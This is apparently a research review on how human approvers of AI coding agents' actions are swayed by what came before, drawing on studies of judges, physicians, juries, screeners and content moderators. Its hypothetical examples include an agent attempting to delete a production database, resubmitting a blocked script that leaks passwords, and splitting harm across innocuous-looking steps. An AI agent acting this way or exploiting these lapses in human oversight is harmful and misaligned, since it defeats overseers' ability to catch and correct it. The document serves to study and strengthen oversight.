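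The main threat to this design is that judges might postpone their worst cases until the murder case is finished. This would be difficult because lawyers and judges usually fix sentencing dates weeks or months ahead, but serious felonies were still slightly more common in the ten days afterward. The model controls for felony class but not for differences in severity within a class. Srinivasan also calculates margins of error as if the sentences were independent, although many came from the same judge, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

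Even if the effect is real, it might not apply to approving agent actions. First-degree murder carries 20 to 60 years in Illinois, so the murderer's sentence may anchor the judge's next one, and an approval gate involves no such number. But simple anchoring should affect all defendants about equally, and the increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others. It was also 211 days larger for the more serious felonies, although that estimate is imprecise and judges have more discretion in those cases.

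Srinivasan thinks judges are harsher on defendants who remind them of the murderer. Anger, fear or a changed view of how common violent crime is could also contribute. A worry for agents is that reviewers might react to the wrong kind of resemblance. After the attempted database deletion, the developer might refuse a harmless command because it also contains the word "delete", and approve the push to the public repository because it looks nothing like the deletion.

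### Doctors and juries

Physicians show a similarly narrow reaction. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined 416,720 visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients who were short of breath. Physicians tested 9.0% of these patients for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can cause shortness of breath. In the ten days after diagnosing an embolism, they raised their testing rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34), an increase of about 15%. None of the later ten-day periods showed a statistically significant increase.

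Diagnosing an embolism made physicians more alert to embolisms specifically. It did not lead them to order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, and diagnosing a collapsed lung did not lead them to test more for embolisms.

Ordering a test is like looking up whether a repository is public, because both are decisions to check and may reveal nothing wrong. Ly's study is therefore a better guide than the sentencing study to whether a reviewer would investigate the next action. But Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful or made up for too little testing before.

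Decisions about hospital admission also carry over from one patient to the next. *Path dependency in physician decisions*, by Jin, Tang and colleagues, found that emergency physicians were more likely to treat a patient the way they had treated the previous one. The tendency was stronger when the right decision was uncertain, when the two patients were similar, and when the physician was tired or inexperienced. Earlier slides on the project, *Autocorrelation in Sequential Medical Decisions*, reported that the severity of the previous patient's condition had no effect of its own. Physicians seemed to repeat their last decision, perhaps to save mental effort.

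Reviewers who repeat their last decision would behave differently from reviewers who react to the severity of the last action. If reviewers only repeat themselves, refusing any action would make them more likely to refuse the next, however mild the first one was. A flagrant action would then matter only because reviewers nearly always refuse it.

Juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, also tended to repeat their previous verdict. In *Jury verdicts*, published by Microeconomic Insights, Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson describe their study of more than 27,000 verdicts from 1751 to 1808. Each jury heard an average of 42 cases in a row, in an order that looked close to random. Juries convicted 69% of defendants who came after a conviction and 59% of those who came after an acquittal. After adjustment, a guilty verdict raised the chance of another by between 6.7% and 14.1%.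 The most recent case had the most influence, especially when it resembled the current one.

Severity may have mattered at the Old Bailey as well. After a case that could end in a death sentence, juries were more likely to convict the next defendant of a lesser offense than the one charged. This could have been stricter or more lenient, since the lesser conviction could have replaced either an acquittal or a conviction on the full charge.

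### Finding one problem and missing another

A flagrant item can also make reviewers miss a subtle one. People who search an image with two targets often find one and miss the other, even if they would have found it on its own. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, after the original idea that people stop looking once they have found something. Psychologists now often call it subsequent search misses, because people who keep looking miss second targets too. They may be looking for more of what they have already found, or the first target may take up memory and attention they need for the rest of the search.

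At an approval gate, the idea that people stop looking after finding a violation should apply mainly within a single item. A developer who refuses the database deletion still has to answer the next prompt. But one item can contain several violations. Suppose the agent asks to run a script that deletes the production database and copies a file of passwords to an outside server. The developer sees the deletion and refuses, which stops both. The agent then resubmits the script without the deletion. If the developer checks only that the deletion is gone before approving the script, it will copy the passwords to the outside server.

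Someone who reviews a whole session afterward is more like the radiologist. A log with 200 actions has no natural stopping point, and the reviewer may feel finished after finding the attempted deletion. Stopping there is reasonable if the reviewer only has to decide whether to shut the agent down, but not if they have to list everything that needs repair.

The other two explanations could also apply to later prompts. A developer who is now looking for deletions may overlook a leak, as Ly's results also suggest. A developer who is still working out whether the backups are intact has less attention for the agent's next request. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with agent actions, so this is an argument by analogy.

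### What decides the direction?

The table compares these results with some of the contrast studies. It also includes a row from *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, by Geiser, Silver and Small, in which participants chose punishments from 0 to 10 for the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. On average they gave Louis CK 4.9 when they judged him first and 5.5 when they judged him right after Weinstein, whose conduct they considered worse.

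| Who decided | What they decided | What came before | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant inspectors | Violations to cite | A bad kitchen | Carry-over |
| Emergency physicians | Whether to test for a clot | A patient with a clot | Carry-over |
| Old Bailey juries | Guilty or not guilty | A guilty verdict | Carry-over |
| Cook County judges | Length of sentence | Sentencing a murderer | Carry-over |
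| Online participants | Punishment from 0 to 10 | A worse offender | Carry-over |
| Spanish students | Length of sentence | Four severe crimes | Contrast |
| Grant interviewers | Yes or no | A candidate who got a "yes" | Contrast |

One explanation is that people show contrast when they rate how bad something is and carry-over when they search for something bad. The evidence on searching fits this well. Inspectors and physicians looked harder or found more, and so did Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers after a visible failure, though the evidence for the programmers is weak. The evidence on rating doesn't fit well, because the judges and Geiser's participants were choosing how severely to punish, much as the Spanish students were, but their punishments shifted in the opposite direction from the students'.

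Geiser and colleagues think that people are reluctant to soften their condemnation of a lesser wrong because doing so seems to play down the harm. In two further experiments, participants gave more similar prison sentences to a pair of offenders when they judged the worse one first. Contrast is therefore less likely after a single flagrant action than after the four severe crimes that the Spanish students judged.

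Similarity cannot explain whether reviewers show carry-over or contrast, because it strengthens both effects. Judges and juries showed more carry-over between similar cases, while interviewers showed more contrast between similar candidates. Uncertainty cannot explain the direction either. Physicians were more likely to repeat their previous decision in uncertain cases, and speed daters showed the most contrast for partners of middling attractiveness.

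How long the effects last is a little more informative. Contrast in the interviews weakened within an hour and was almost gone the next day, whereas the inspectors' carry-over was still present the next day and the judges' lasted for weeks. A reviewer might therefore find the next request mild by comparison and still be more suspicious for the rest of the week. The judge and physician studies can't rule this out, because their results are averaged over ten days and reveal little about the next case. The inspector and jury studies did measure the next case and found carry-over.

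Another difference is whether people are choosing among candidates or applying a rule. Bindler and Hjalmarsson point out that an employer may properly consider the quality of the other applicants, while a court should consider only the case in front of it. Interviewers and speed daters have to compare people, but inspectors and juries are supposed to apply a fixed standard. Approval is closer to inspection, because leaking code doesn't become acceptable when the agent has already tried something worse. This explanation has exceptions too. Asylum judges also apply a rule, yet Ibanez and Toffel cite a study in which the judges were more likely to grant a request just after refusing one.

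The last explanation is that reviewers treat the first item as evidence about the source of the next. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen leads inspectors to expect poor compliance elsewhere, and so to look harder for it. But the next restaurant had different owners, and the judges' next defendant had no part in the murder, so in both studies people became stricter toward someone who had given them little or no reason to.

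The user of a coding agent has a much better reason to become stricter. The same agent that tried to delete the database is now requesting access to every repository, and it may have misunderstood the task or be following instructions hidden in a file. Suppose the attempt raises the chance that its next action is bad from one in 200 to one in 50. By the formula for the best criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should then refuse 91% of bad actions instead of 74%, and 26% of harmless ones instead of 9%.

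That argument is weaker for a queue reviewer whose next item comes from a different agent. If both agents run on the same model, one agent's behavior is some evidence of how the other will behave, but it is stronger evidence of that agent's own next step.

### How likely is carry-over at an approval gate?

Contrast and carry-over can happen together, and the field studies don't show which would be larger. In the earlier example, the developer had a 14% chance of both reading and refusing the request for access to every repository. If the chance of reading rose by 15%, like the physicians' testing, and the chance of refusing after reading fell by 15%, like the grant interviewers' votes, the chance of both would still be about 14%.

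Carry-over is still more likely for a user, whose attention has so much room to increase. Someone who approves prompts by reflex can easily start reading three times as many, and an attempt to delete a production database is a stronger reason to do so than one more patient with a clot. The user also has good reason to distrust that particular agent. The odds are perhaps two to one that a user would refuse more of the bad actions that come next. They are closer to even for a queue reviewer who already reads every item and whose next item comes from an unrelated agent.

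The size of the effect is even less certain. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If carry-over raised that rate by 15%, the relative increase in testing that Ly found, they would still catch fewer than 16%. A real scare could raise the rate far more, but reviewers might apply the extra care mainly to actions that resemble the one that scared them.

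## What does a run of harmless items do to the next decision?

A long run of approvals probably makes people more likely to approve the next action, even a bad one. In the main field study of sequential decisions, judges, loan officers and umpires instead tended to switch away from their last answer. But they said both yes and no fairly often, whereas someone approving an agent's actions hardly ever says no.

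Suppose the developer has approved 50 routine actions in a row and the 51st is the push to the public repository. The run could affect this decision even if the developer started reviewing only recently and knows how rare bad actions are overall. There are three possible explanations for such an effect, and they make different predictions.

| Effect of the run | If the 51st action is the push | If the 51st action is harmless |
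|---|---|---|
| A bad action seems due | More likely to refuse | More likely to refuse |
| Bad actions seem rarer than before | Less likely to refuse | Less likely to refuse |
| Approving becomes automatic | Less likely to refuse, and may regret it at once | Approves faster |

### Waiting for the streak to end

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for signs that professionals fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end. They studied US asylum rulings, baseball umpires' calls on whether a pitch was a strike, and an experiment in which Indian loan officers judged old loan applications.

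| | Asylum judges | Loan officers | Umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" decisions | 29% | about 73% | 30% |
| Change in the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" | −0.5 points | −8 points under flat pay | −0.9 points |
| Change where the effect was stronger | −3.3 points | −23 points | −1.5 points |

The stronger figure for judges is for those who neither granted nor denied nearly every case, when they heard two cases of the same type on the same day. The figure for loan officers is for those with moderate approval rates, and it implies that the order of the files reversed about 9% of their decisions. The figure for umpires is for calls on consecutive pitches.

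Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain these results. Courts assigned asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges heard them in order of filing. In the loan experiment, the files came in random order. Pitchers choose where to throw, but a tracking system recorded each pitch's location, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place.

The effect grew with the length of the streak. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials. The effect was about three times as large when consecutive applicants had the same nationality, and smaller among experienced judges. Loan officers alternated less if they had more experience or spent longer on the file. They also alternated less when their pay depended on being right than when they earned a flat 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad.

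In the loan experiment, most sets of six files contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this would have been right to expect a bad loan after several good ones. Chen and colleagues counter that the officers had been told the files were random draws from a large pool. Officers paid for accuracy also had the most reason to exploit the pattern, yet they alternated least.

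Contrast is harder to rule out because either bias could lead a judge to deny asylum, and the data record only the decision. The gambler's fallacy leads a judge to expect a weak case before opening the file, while contrast makes the case seem weak compared with the last one. If contrast were at work, an especially strong previous case should have had more influence than one that barely succeeded. The researchers found no reliable sign of this among judges or loan officers, but their measures of case quality were rough. Umpires were slightly more likely to call the next pitch a ball when the previous one was an obvious strike, which is consistent with contrast.

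Neither explanation gives much reason to expect extra refusals in an agent queue. The effect was close to zero among judges who granted fewer than 20% or more than 80% of similar cases, and a user who approves 97% of prompts is well above 80%.

The fallacy has little effect when bad items are rare. After 50 harmless actions, a developer who believes that every 200 actions must include exactly one bad one would put the chance that the next is bad at one in 150 instead of one in 200. If they have a d′ of 2, treat a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm and set their criterion accordingly, their chance of refusing the push rises from 74% to 79%. They would also have to keep count, which seems unlikely for someone clicking through prompts.

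The fallacy could matter more just after a refusal. A reviewer who has stopped an agent from deleting a database may feel that a second bad action so soon is unlikely, and relax. That would be a mistake, because an agent that has been stopped often tries another way to reach the same goal.

### The last few dozen items

People also learn how common targets are from the items they have seen. When Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence over 1,000 trials, people's behavior lagged behind the true rate. From the size of the lag, the researchers estimated that people were drawing on about the last four dozen trials.

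In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) tested whether a much shorter stretch matters. Fifteen people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, in blocks where 6%, 50% or 94% of bags contained a weapon. As usual, people gave up sooner on bags without weapons when weapons were rarer overall, after 1.2 seconds in the 6% block compared with 2.7 seconds in the 94% block.

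Within a block, though, some stretches had more weapons than others by chance. The number of weapons in the last ten bags had no reliable effect on how long people searched an empty one. The same was true for the last 5, 7 and 20 bags. The researchers also analyzed a larger set of data, in which 20 people each did 600 searches for a letter T among Ls. There, each additional target in the last ten displays did lengthen the search, but only by about 28 milliseconds.

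In a further experiment, a symbol before each bag told people how likely it was to contain a weapon. They learned what the symbols meant and searched a little longer when a weapon was more likely, but they missed about as many weapons. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that people estimate how common weapons are from several dozen trials, that each trial shifts the estimate slightly, and that being told the odds can't fully override it.

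If approvers work the same way, the first 50 harmless actions should matter much more than the next 50. When one action in 200 is bad, a random stretch of 50 has a 78% chance of containing no bad ones, so someone who judges how common bad actions are from the last 50 or so would usually have none to count. More harmless actions could hardly lower that estimate. It could fall furthest for newcomers who expect trouble and for reviewers whose queue has just changed from many bad items to few.

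### A criterion that moves after every answer

An older theory explains how a run could make people either stricter or more lenient. Treisman and Williams (1984), in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*, propose that people adjust their criterion after every trial. In their experiments people said whether they had detected a faint signal. At an approval gate, the equivalent of saying "yes" is refusing an action. The theory works as follows:

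1. A person starts with a reference criterion, based on past experience, the costs of mistakes and how common signals are.
2. Each answer then shifts the criterion by a fixed amount. A "yes" lowers it, making another "yes" easier, and a "no" raises it. The shift shrinks by the same amount on every later trial until it is gone. Treisman and Williams call this tracking.
3. Each item also pulls the criterion toward its own position on the scale, and an item further away pulls harder. These pulls usually fade more slowly. This is stabilizing.
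4. The criterion on any trial is the reference level plus whatever remains of all the earlier shifts.

Tracking makes sense because events tend to cluster. A predator that has just glimpsed prey is more likely to see it again, so it should accept weaker evidence for a while. Stabilizing guards against a badly placed criterion, since someone who has said "no" 50 times in a row may be demanding too much evidence.

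The experiments measured tracking in seven people, who listened or watched for a signal that, unknown to them, was present at the same faint level on every trial. Six of them tended to repeat their last answer. On average, a "no" raised the criterion by 0.27 standard deviations, and the shift shrank by 0.08 per trial, so it lasted for three more trials. The table applies those averages to a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who would catch 74% of bad actions at the reference criterion.

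| Recent decisions | Shift in criterion | Chance of refusing a bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more approvals in a row | +0.36 | 62% |
| A refusal, after a run of approvals | −0.04 | 76% |
| That refusal, then one approval | +0.12 | 70% |
| That refusal, then two approvals | +0.27 | 65% |

On these figures, tracking has the same effect after 50 approvals as after three. At an approval gate, the effect may not last even three approvals. Three trials took about 12 seconds in the experiment, and Treisman and Williams could not tell whether the effect depended on the number of trials or the elapsed time. If it depended on time, it would be gone before the next prompt whenever an agent worked for a minute in between.

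Stabilizing works against tracking here. Fifty harmless actions, all low in suspicion, would pull the criterion down toward them and make the developer readier to refuse. Treisman and Williams expect tracking to be stronger in familiar tasks, where people already trust their criterion, and stabilizing to be stronger in strange or difficult ones. When they removed the signal altogether but still led people to expect it on half the trials, three of four people tended to alternate their answers. If their prediction holds for agent review, a developer who has used an agent for months should drift toward approval, while someone new to reviewing might become readier to refuse.

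The theory also suggests that reliable feedback could weaken or switch off stabilizing. That fits the later finding by Lyu and colleagues that people widened their idea of "blue" only when they got no feedback.

According to the theory, a flagrant item such as an attempted database deletion has two opposing effects on the criterion. Refusing the deletion lowers the criterion through tracking, which is carry-over. The deletion also raises the criterion through stabilizing, because it lies far up the scale, and this is contrast. But Treisman and Williams assume that people ignore items wildly out of range when they stabilize. For example, someone listening for faint clicks may adjust after a loud click but not after a slammed door. If reviewers treat a deletion as out of range, only the carry-over would remain. Nobody has tested this with agent actions.

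### Pressing the same key

The developer may also approve the push because their finger is already moving. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search experiment, people who could reverse their last answer corrected many of their misses. People without that option also seemed to notice their mistakes. After missing a rare tool, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next picture than on the one before the miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

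But Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, reports that the option to correct had only a marginal effect when the search was difficult. This is unsurprising, because people can take back a hasty keypress only if they saw the target. An undo button might help a developer who realizes they have just approved a command to wipe the database, but it would do little for one who never checked where a push was going.

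Wanting to do well doesn't solve the problem either. Miyazaki had students search pictures for tools, with and without two cameras pointed at the students, and told them that someone would analyze the video. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, the students missed 31% of the tools with the cameras on them and 33% without.

People miss rare targets even when they haven't been repeating the same keypress. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, had 16 people search displays that alternated strictly between a 95% and a 5% chance of containing a target. This prevented long runs of "absent" answers, yet people still missed more targets in the 5% displays. The strict alternation may have created its own rhythm, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out habit as a cause.

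In the same study, the effect was roughly twice as large when the rare target had its own color as when it looked the same as the common one. Seeing a target recently also seems to make the next one of its kind easier to recognize. After 50 harmless actions, the developer has no recent example of a leak to help them recognize this one.

*Search Termination Time in Visual Search is Determined by Expectation* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011), a short abstract, reports that overall prevalence had a significant effect on how quickly people gave up a search, but the number of "no" answers in a row did not. This is another reason to doubt that keypresses are the main cause.

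All these people had to look at every picture, but someone at an approval gate can stop looking, and research on computer security warnings suggests that many do. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues studied habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. They tracked the brain activity and eye movements of people viewing security warnings over five days. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. They also ran a three-week experiment in which people installing apps on their phones became markedly less likely to heed permission warnings. The decline was slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

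An agent's permission prompt is much more like a phone permission warning than a suitcase X-ray. Both the prompt and the warning interrupt someone who is trying to do something else, and the person can dismiss either with one tap.

### Which explanation fits a queue of approvals?

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A growing sense that a bad action was due should have led them to catch more, and so should stabilizing. Either may have had a weak effect, but a stronger one made the testers more likely to approve commands.

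Tracking can't account for the decline. If the testers' sensitivity stayed the same, their criterion rose by about 0.7 standard deviations. Tracking would have raised it by at most about half that, all within the first few prompts.

A falling estimate of how common bad commands are fits the timing better, since people seem to build that estimate over several dozen items. Habituation fits the timing too, and it also explains why the hit rate was so low from the start, because the testers had presumably clicked through thousands of permission dialogs before the study. Developers' own reports slightly strengthen the case for habituation. Many say they skim prompts or approve them without close review, whereas someone who had only concluded that bad commands are rare might still read each one and require strong evidence before refusing it.

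A long run of harmless items probably affects a user most through habituation, less through lowered expectations and much less through stray keypresses. The odds are perhaps five to one that a user is less likely to refuse a bad action after 50 approvals than after five. The odds are lower for a queue reviewer who has to read every item, mostly judges matters of degree and never hears about mistakes, because people sometimes become stricter under those conditions.

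The explanations also imply different remedies. One refusal interrupts a run of identical keypresses, but it would barely change the developer's estimate of how common bad actions are if that estimate is based on several dozen items. A night's sleep partly restores attention to warnings but gives the developer no reason to raise that estimate. Moving the approve button might stop an automatic click, but the developer would still have to read where the push is going.

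## What does content moderation show about judging long streams?

People who label posts for hate speech seem to become slightly less likely to call a post hateful as they work through a batch. In other text-labeling tasks, a labeler's last answer also influences the next one. But most of the people studied were paid online labelers, not working moderators, and no study found so far varies how severe the preceding post is.

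### Why moderation resembles agent review

Content moderators judge text using rules that people interpret differently, unlike baggage screeners, who look for objects such as guns that are either in the bag or not. Park et al. (2025), in *HateBuffer*, asked 80 Korean speakers to decide which of 100 online comments to delete as hate speech. Half the comments were hateful according to the researchers' labels. Among the 20 people who saw the original wording, one deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%, although everyone had received the same definition of hate speech.

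An apparent miss in content moderation may be a disagreement about the rule. The same is true in agent approval when the acceptability of an action is a matter of degree. Two careful developers could disagree about whether an agent needs access to a second repository, just as two moderators could disagree about whether an insult is hateful.

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* reports that people who labeled the same items for hate speech more than once matched their own earlier labels less often than researchers usually assume. This inconsistency makes sequence effects harder to detect, because a moderator who keeps a post on Monday and removes it on Tuesday may have been influenced by the post before it or may simply be inconsistent.

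Moderators often need information that isn't in the post. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer moderators of Reddit communities. Over 84% said they at least sometimes leave the review queue to find more context. Most often they read the surrounding conversation, but they also check the user's history or how colleagues handled similar posts. One moderator of a community about books searches the web to check whether a cover is real. A developer reviewing an agent's actions does much the same when looking up whether a repository is public.

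### How a post reaches a moderator

On Reddit, posts and comments enter the moderation queue when users report them or automated filters catch them. Each community can write rules for its own filter. Moderators approve or remove each item. When a filter holds back a post, the queue works like an approval gate, because nobody else sees the post until a moderator approves it.

In the survey, 56 of the 106 moderators who used the queue went straight through it at least some of the time. Some began with the newest items because those discussions were still active, and others began with the oldest because that seemed fairer. A few cleared the obvious cases first, then turned to older or more serious ones. One moderator said a queue of under 150 items takes less than ten minutes, or about four seconds per item when the queue is close to that size.

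In *Modeling the Modqueue*, an earlier simulation of the same queue, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) suggest that dealing with each report as soon as its urgency requires matters more than working quickly. They also cite a finding that Reddit moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments. Many of the rest may never have reached the queue, so a moderator's hit rate on queued items would be a poor measure of how much harmful content stays up.

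Large companies decide the order in which their reviewers see posts. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a change from reviewing reports in chronological order to ranking them with software. Before the change, reviewers often spent too much time on posts that were harmless or only mildly bad. Meta says the ranking depends on how harmful a post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Software handles the clear cases, and people get more of the severe, unusual and ambiguous ones.

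Ranking should therefore raise the prevalence of violations in the human queue, which the search experiments suggest would reduce misses. But a reviewer who works down a list sorted by severity sees worse posts before milder ones. If contrast occurs in moderation, this order would be the most likely to produce it.

Meta has been shifting content review from people to AI. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half the company's content review. In November, Dupré (2026) relayed complaints from Meta employees in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some human teams have shrunk by half. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Those averages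 don't show whether AI or people are better at judging the ambiguous posts that people are supposed to handle.

### Fifty tweets in a row

The best evidence on how judgments of harmful text change over a batch comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*. They analyzed the work of 908 people in the US who each labeled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The researchers had randomly sorted 3,000 tweets into batches and put each batch in random order, so tweets near the end should have been about as bad as those near the beginning.

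People called roughly 31% of tweets hateful and 59% offensive at the start of a batch. By the 50th tweet, they were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call a tweet hateful and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive, which are relative falls of about 9% and 8%.

Even this small decline is less certain than it looks. The published margins of error are about what one would get by treating all 44,550 judgments as independent, but about 15 people judged each tweet, and everyone who judged a batch saw it in the same order. If slightly milder tweets happened to land late in several batches, all 15 people would have rated them milder, which would look like an effect of position.

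Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the cause. Alternatively, people may have called too many tweets hateful at first and then used the label less readily, much as the mammogram readers did. The study measured how often people applied each label, not whether they were right, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The layout of the task mattered more than position. In earlier work by the same group, putting the two questions on two screens instead of one changed how often people applied the labels by five to seven points.

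*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that people judging whether statements were true also sped up as they went along. The average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first of four batches to 140 in the last, and the judgments were worse in later batches. The paper attributes the speed-up within a task to learning, but suggests that spending less time may have contributed to the lower quality.

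The labelers' decline is tiny compared with that of Anthropic's testers, whose hit rate fell by about 70% after 50 or more prompts. Making 50 judgments in a row therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the testers' decline. However, the labelers also had no other task to get back to and could expect to find something hateful or offensive every few tweets.

### The influence of the last answer

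Beck and colleagues couldn't test for contrast or carry-over because any given tweet always had the same tweet before it. They would have needed some people to judge a tweet after a severe one and others to judge it after a mild one.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied whether people's previous answers affected their next ones, though in tasks with no harmful text. They compared each answer with the one the same person had just given, after accounting for the answer experts considered correct. If people judged every item on its own merits, the previous answer should not have helped to predict the next.

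Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In one, people decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. People who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time were less likely to give an answer if they had just given the same one. The odds were 16% lower in the sentence task and 43% lower in the event task. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this.

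The effect was not statistically significant when Mathur and colleagues included everyone. They suspect that including people who gave the same answer to every item obscured it. Someone who isn't reading the items can't be influenced by the previous one, and the same would be true of a developer who approves every prompt by reflex.

In a third task, earlier ratings carried over into later ones. People used a 100-point scale to rate how well a translation captured the meaning of the original. Their ratings were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a translation they had rated highly than after one they had rated poorly. Averaging the ratings of 15 people reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. A different order for each person would have let these errors cancel out.

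Among the more reliable raters, the previous rating had about two thirds less influence on the next one in the last third of a 100-item set than in the first. Mathur and colleagues think people were still working out how to use the scale at the beginning. A new reviewer who scores each agent action for risk might also need time to learn the scale.

The rating task produced carry-over, and the two-answer tasks produced alternation. This is further evidence that people don't always show contrast when they rate items. But neither finding is a good guide to an approval gate, where users rarely give a numerical rating and hardly ever refuse.

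Later research on hate speech has not filled the gap either. *Who and What?* (2026), which examines why people label offensive language differently, lists item order among the influences it did not account for.

### Do severe posts change moderators' judgment?

Desensitization could mean that moderators who have seen a great deal of severe material leave up posts they would once have removed. This would be a lasting change in their standard, whereas a contrast effect from the previous post might last only minutes.

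A survey experiment in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) provides some evidence of a contrast effect. People who said they had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating a new comment as toxic. If half of other people would rate a comment as toxic, about 44% of this group would. The researchers suggest that people may excuse a comment because they have seen worse.

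People who are quick to call things toxic should also remember witnessing more toxic content, which would have produced the opposite of this result. But people who have seen a lot of toxic content probably also spend more time online, and may differ from others in many ways. Participants also reported their past exposure after rating the comments, so the ratings could have influenced their answers.

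The kind of exposure matters too. People who had been targets of toxic content had 48% higher odds of rating a new comment as toxic. By analogy, a developer who once lost a database because of an agent might judge agent actions more strictly.

The evidence that harmful material affects how moderators feel is more direct. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% of people who labeled toxic text said at least once that the work hurt their well-being more than similar tasks without such language. Park and colleagues measured participants' mood before and after they judged their 100 comments, on a scale from −24 to 24. Among people who saw the original wording, average mood fell from 12 to about 2 during the 18-minute task, and fatigue rose. However, no group judged only harmless comments, so some of the change may have come from doing a tedious task.

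The same experiment tested whether making hateful comments seem milder would make people delete fewer of them. One group saw versions that hid the target of the hatred, another saw versions with softer wording, and a third saw versions with both changes but could reveal the original.

| Version of the comments | Severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes to judge all 100 |
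|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 18.1 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with the option to reveal | 3.58 | 71% | 25.2 |

All three groups rated the hateful comments as less severe, but the differences in how many they deleted were small enough to be due to chance. With 20 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the experiment could have missed a real change. Still, people can find something less shocking and continue to refuse it. The two groups that read softened wording also took much longer, and more careful reading may have offset any greater leniency.

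Some people who saw the original comments worried that their opinions were shifting. One had begun to wonder whether the baseball players under attack really had done something wrong. A person's opinion of the target could change in this way without any change in what they consider hateful.

Research on working moderators has focused on their health. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators at an international contractor, and used clinical interviews to compare moderators in the US with technology support workers. Its measures include post-traumatic stress, depression and substance use. Researchers could test whether moderation also changes people's standards by having new moderators and a comparison group in other jobs judge the same borderline posts, then judge them again months later.

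### What applies to agent actions?

Most of the distress that content moderators feel probably doesn't extend to people who approve agent actions. A command that deletes a database may alarm a developer, but reading it is far less disturbing than reading threats and abuse all day. Getting used to minor violations is a more plausible risk for them, though the only evidence for it is a single correlation among people rating comments online.

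The small decline over 50 tweets is most relevant to a queue reviewer who must judge every item and regularly sees bad ones. There is little reason to expect so small a decline in a user who is trying to finish other work and rarely sees a bad action.

The biggest difference between moderating comments and reviewing agent actions is how much an item reveals by itself. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), two groups judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, one with the surrounding conversation and one without. The context changed the verdict on only 13 comments (5.2%), making nine seem toxic and four seem harmless. People could usually judge a comment from its own words.

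Context made a much larger difference in the experiment with four approval screens than it did for the Wikipedia comments. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the comments were a random sample, while the experiment was designed so that half of the agent's actions broke the user's instructions. An agent can also do harm through steps that each look harmless. Suppose it copies a file of passwords into a project folder in the morning and pushes the folder to a public repository in the afternoon. A reviewer who sees only the push can't tell that it will leak the passwords.

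When a labeler judges tweets in random order, the previous tweet has no bearing on the next, so any influence it has on the labeler's judgment is an error. But an agent's previous action may be the best evidence about its next one, so its influence on a reviewer isn't necessarily an error. Reddit moderators already reason this way within a conversation. One told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that finding a comment that breaks a rule is a reason to read the rest of the thread, because other people are probably breaking it too.

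An experiment on how people approve agent actions would therefore have to separate bias from reasonable suspicion, for example by testing whether one agent's flagrant action also changes how reviewers judge an unrelated agent.

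## Do planted tests and second reviewers help?

A few planted tests are enough to measure how many bad actions reviewers miss. Planted tests can also raise detection, but only if they are numerous and resemble real bad actions, and they often increase false alarms. Adding a second reviewer also catches more bad actions, unless both reviewers lack the same information. Most of this evidence comes from baggage screening, mammography and laboratory searches, because no study found so far has tested either remedy on people approving agent actions.

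### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners see real bombs so rarely that many airports show them fake ones. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a screener who flags the fake is immediately told it was a test. The system also records the share of fakes each screener finds.

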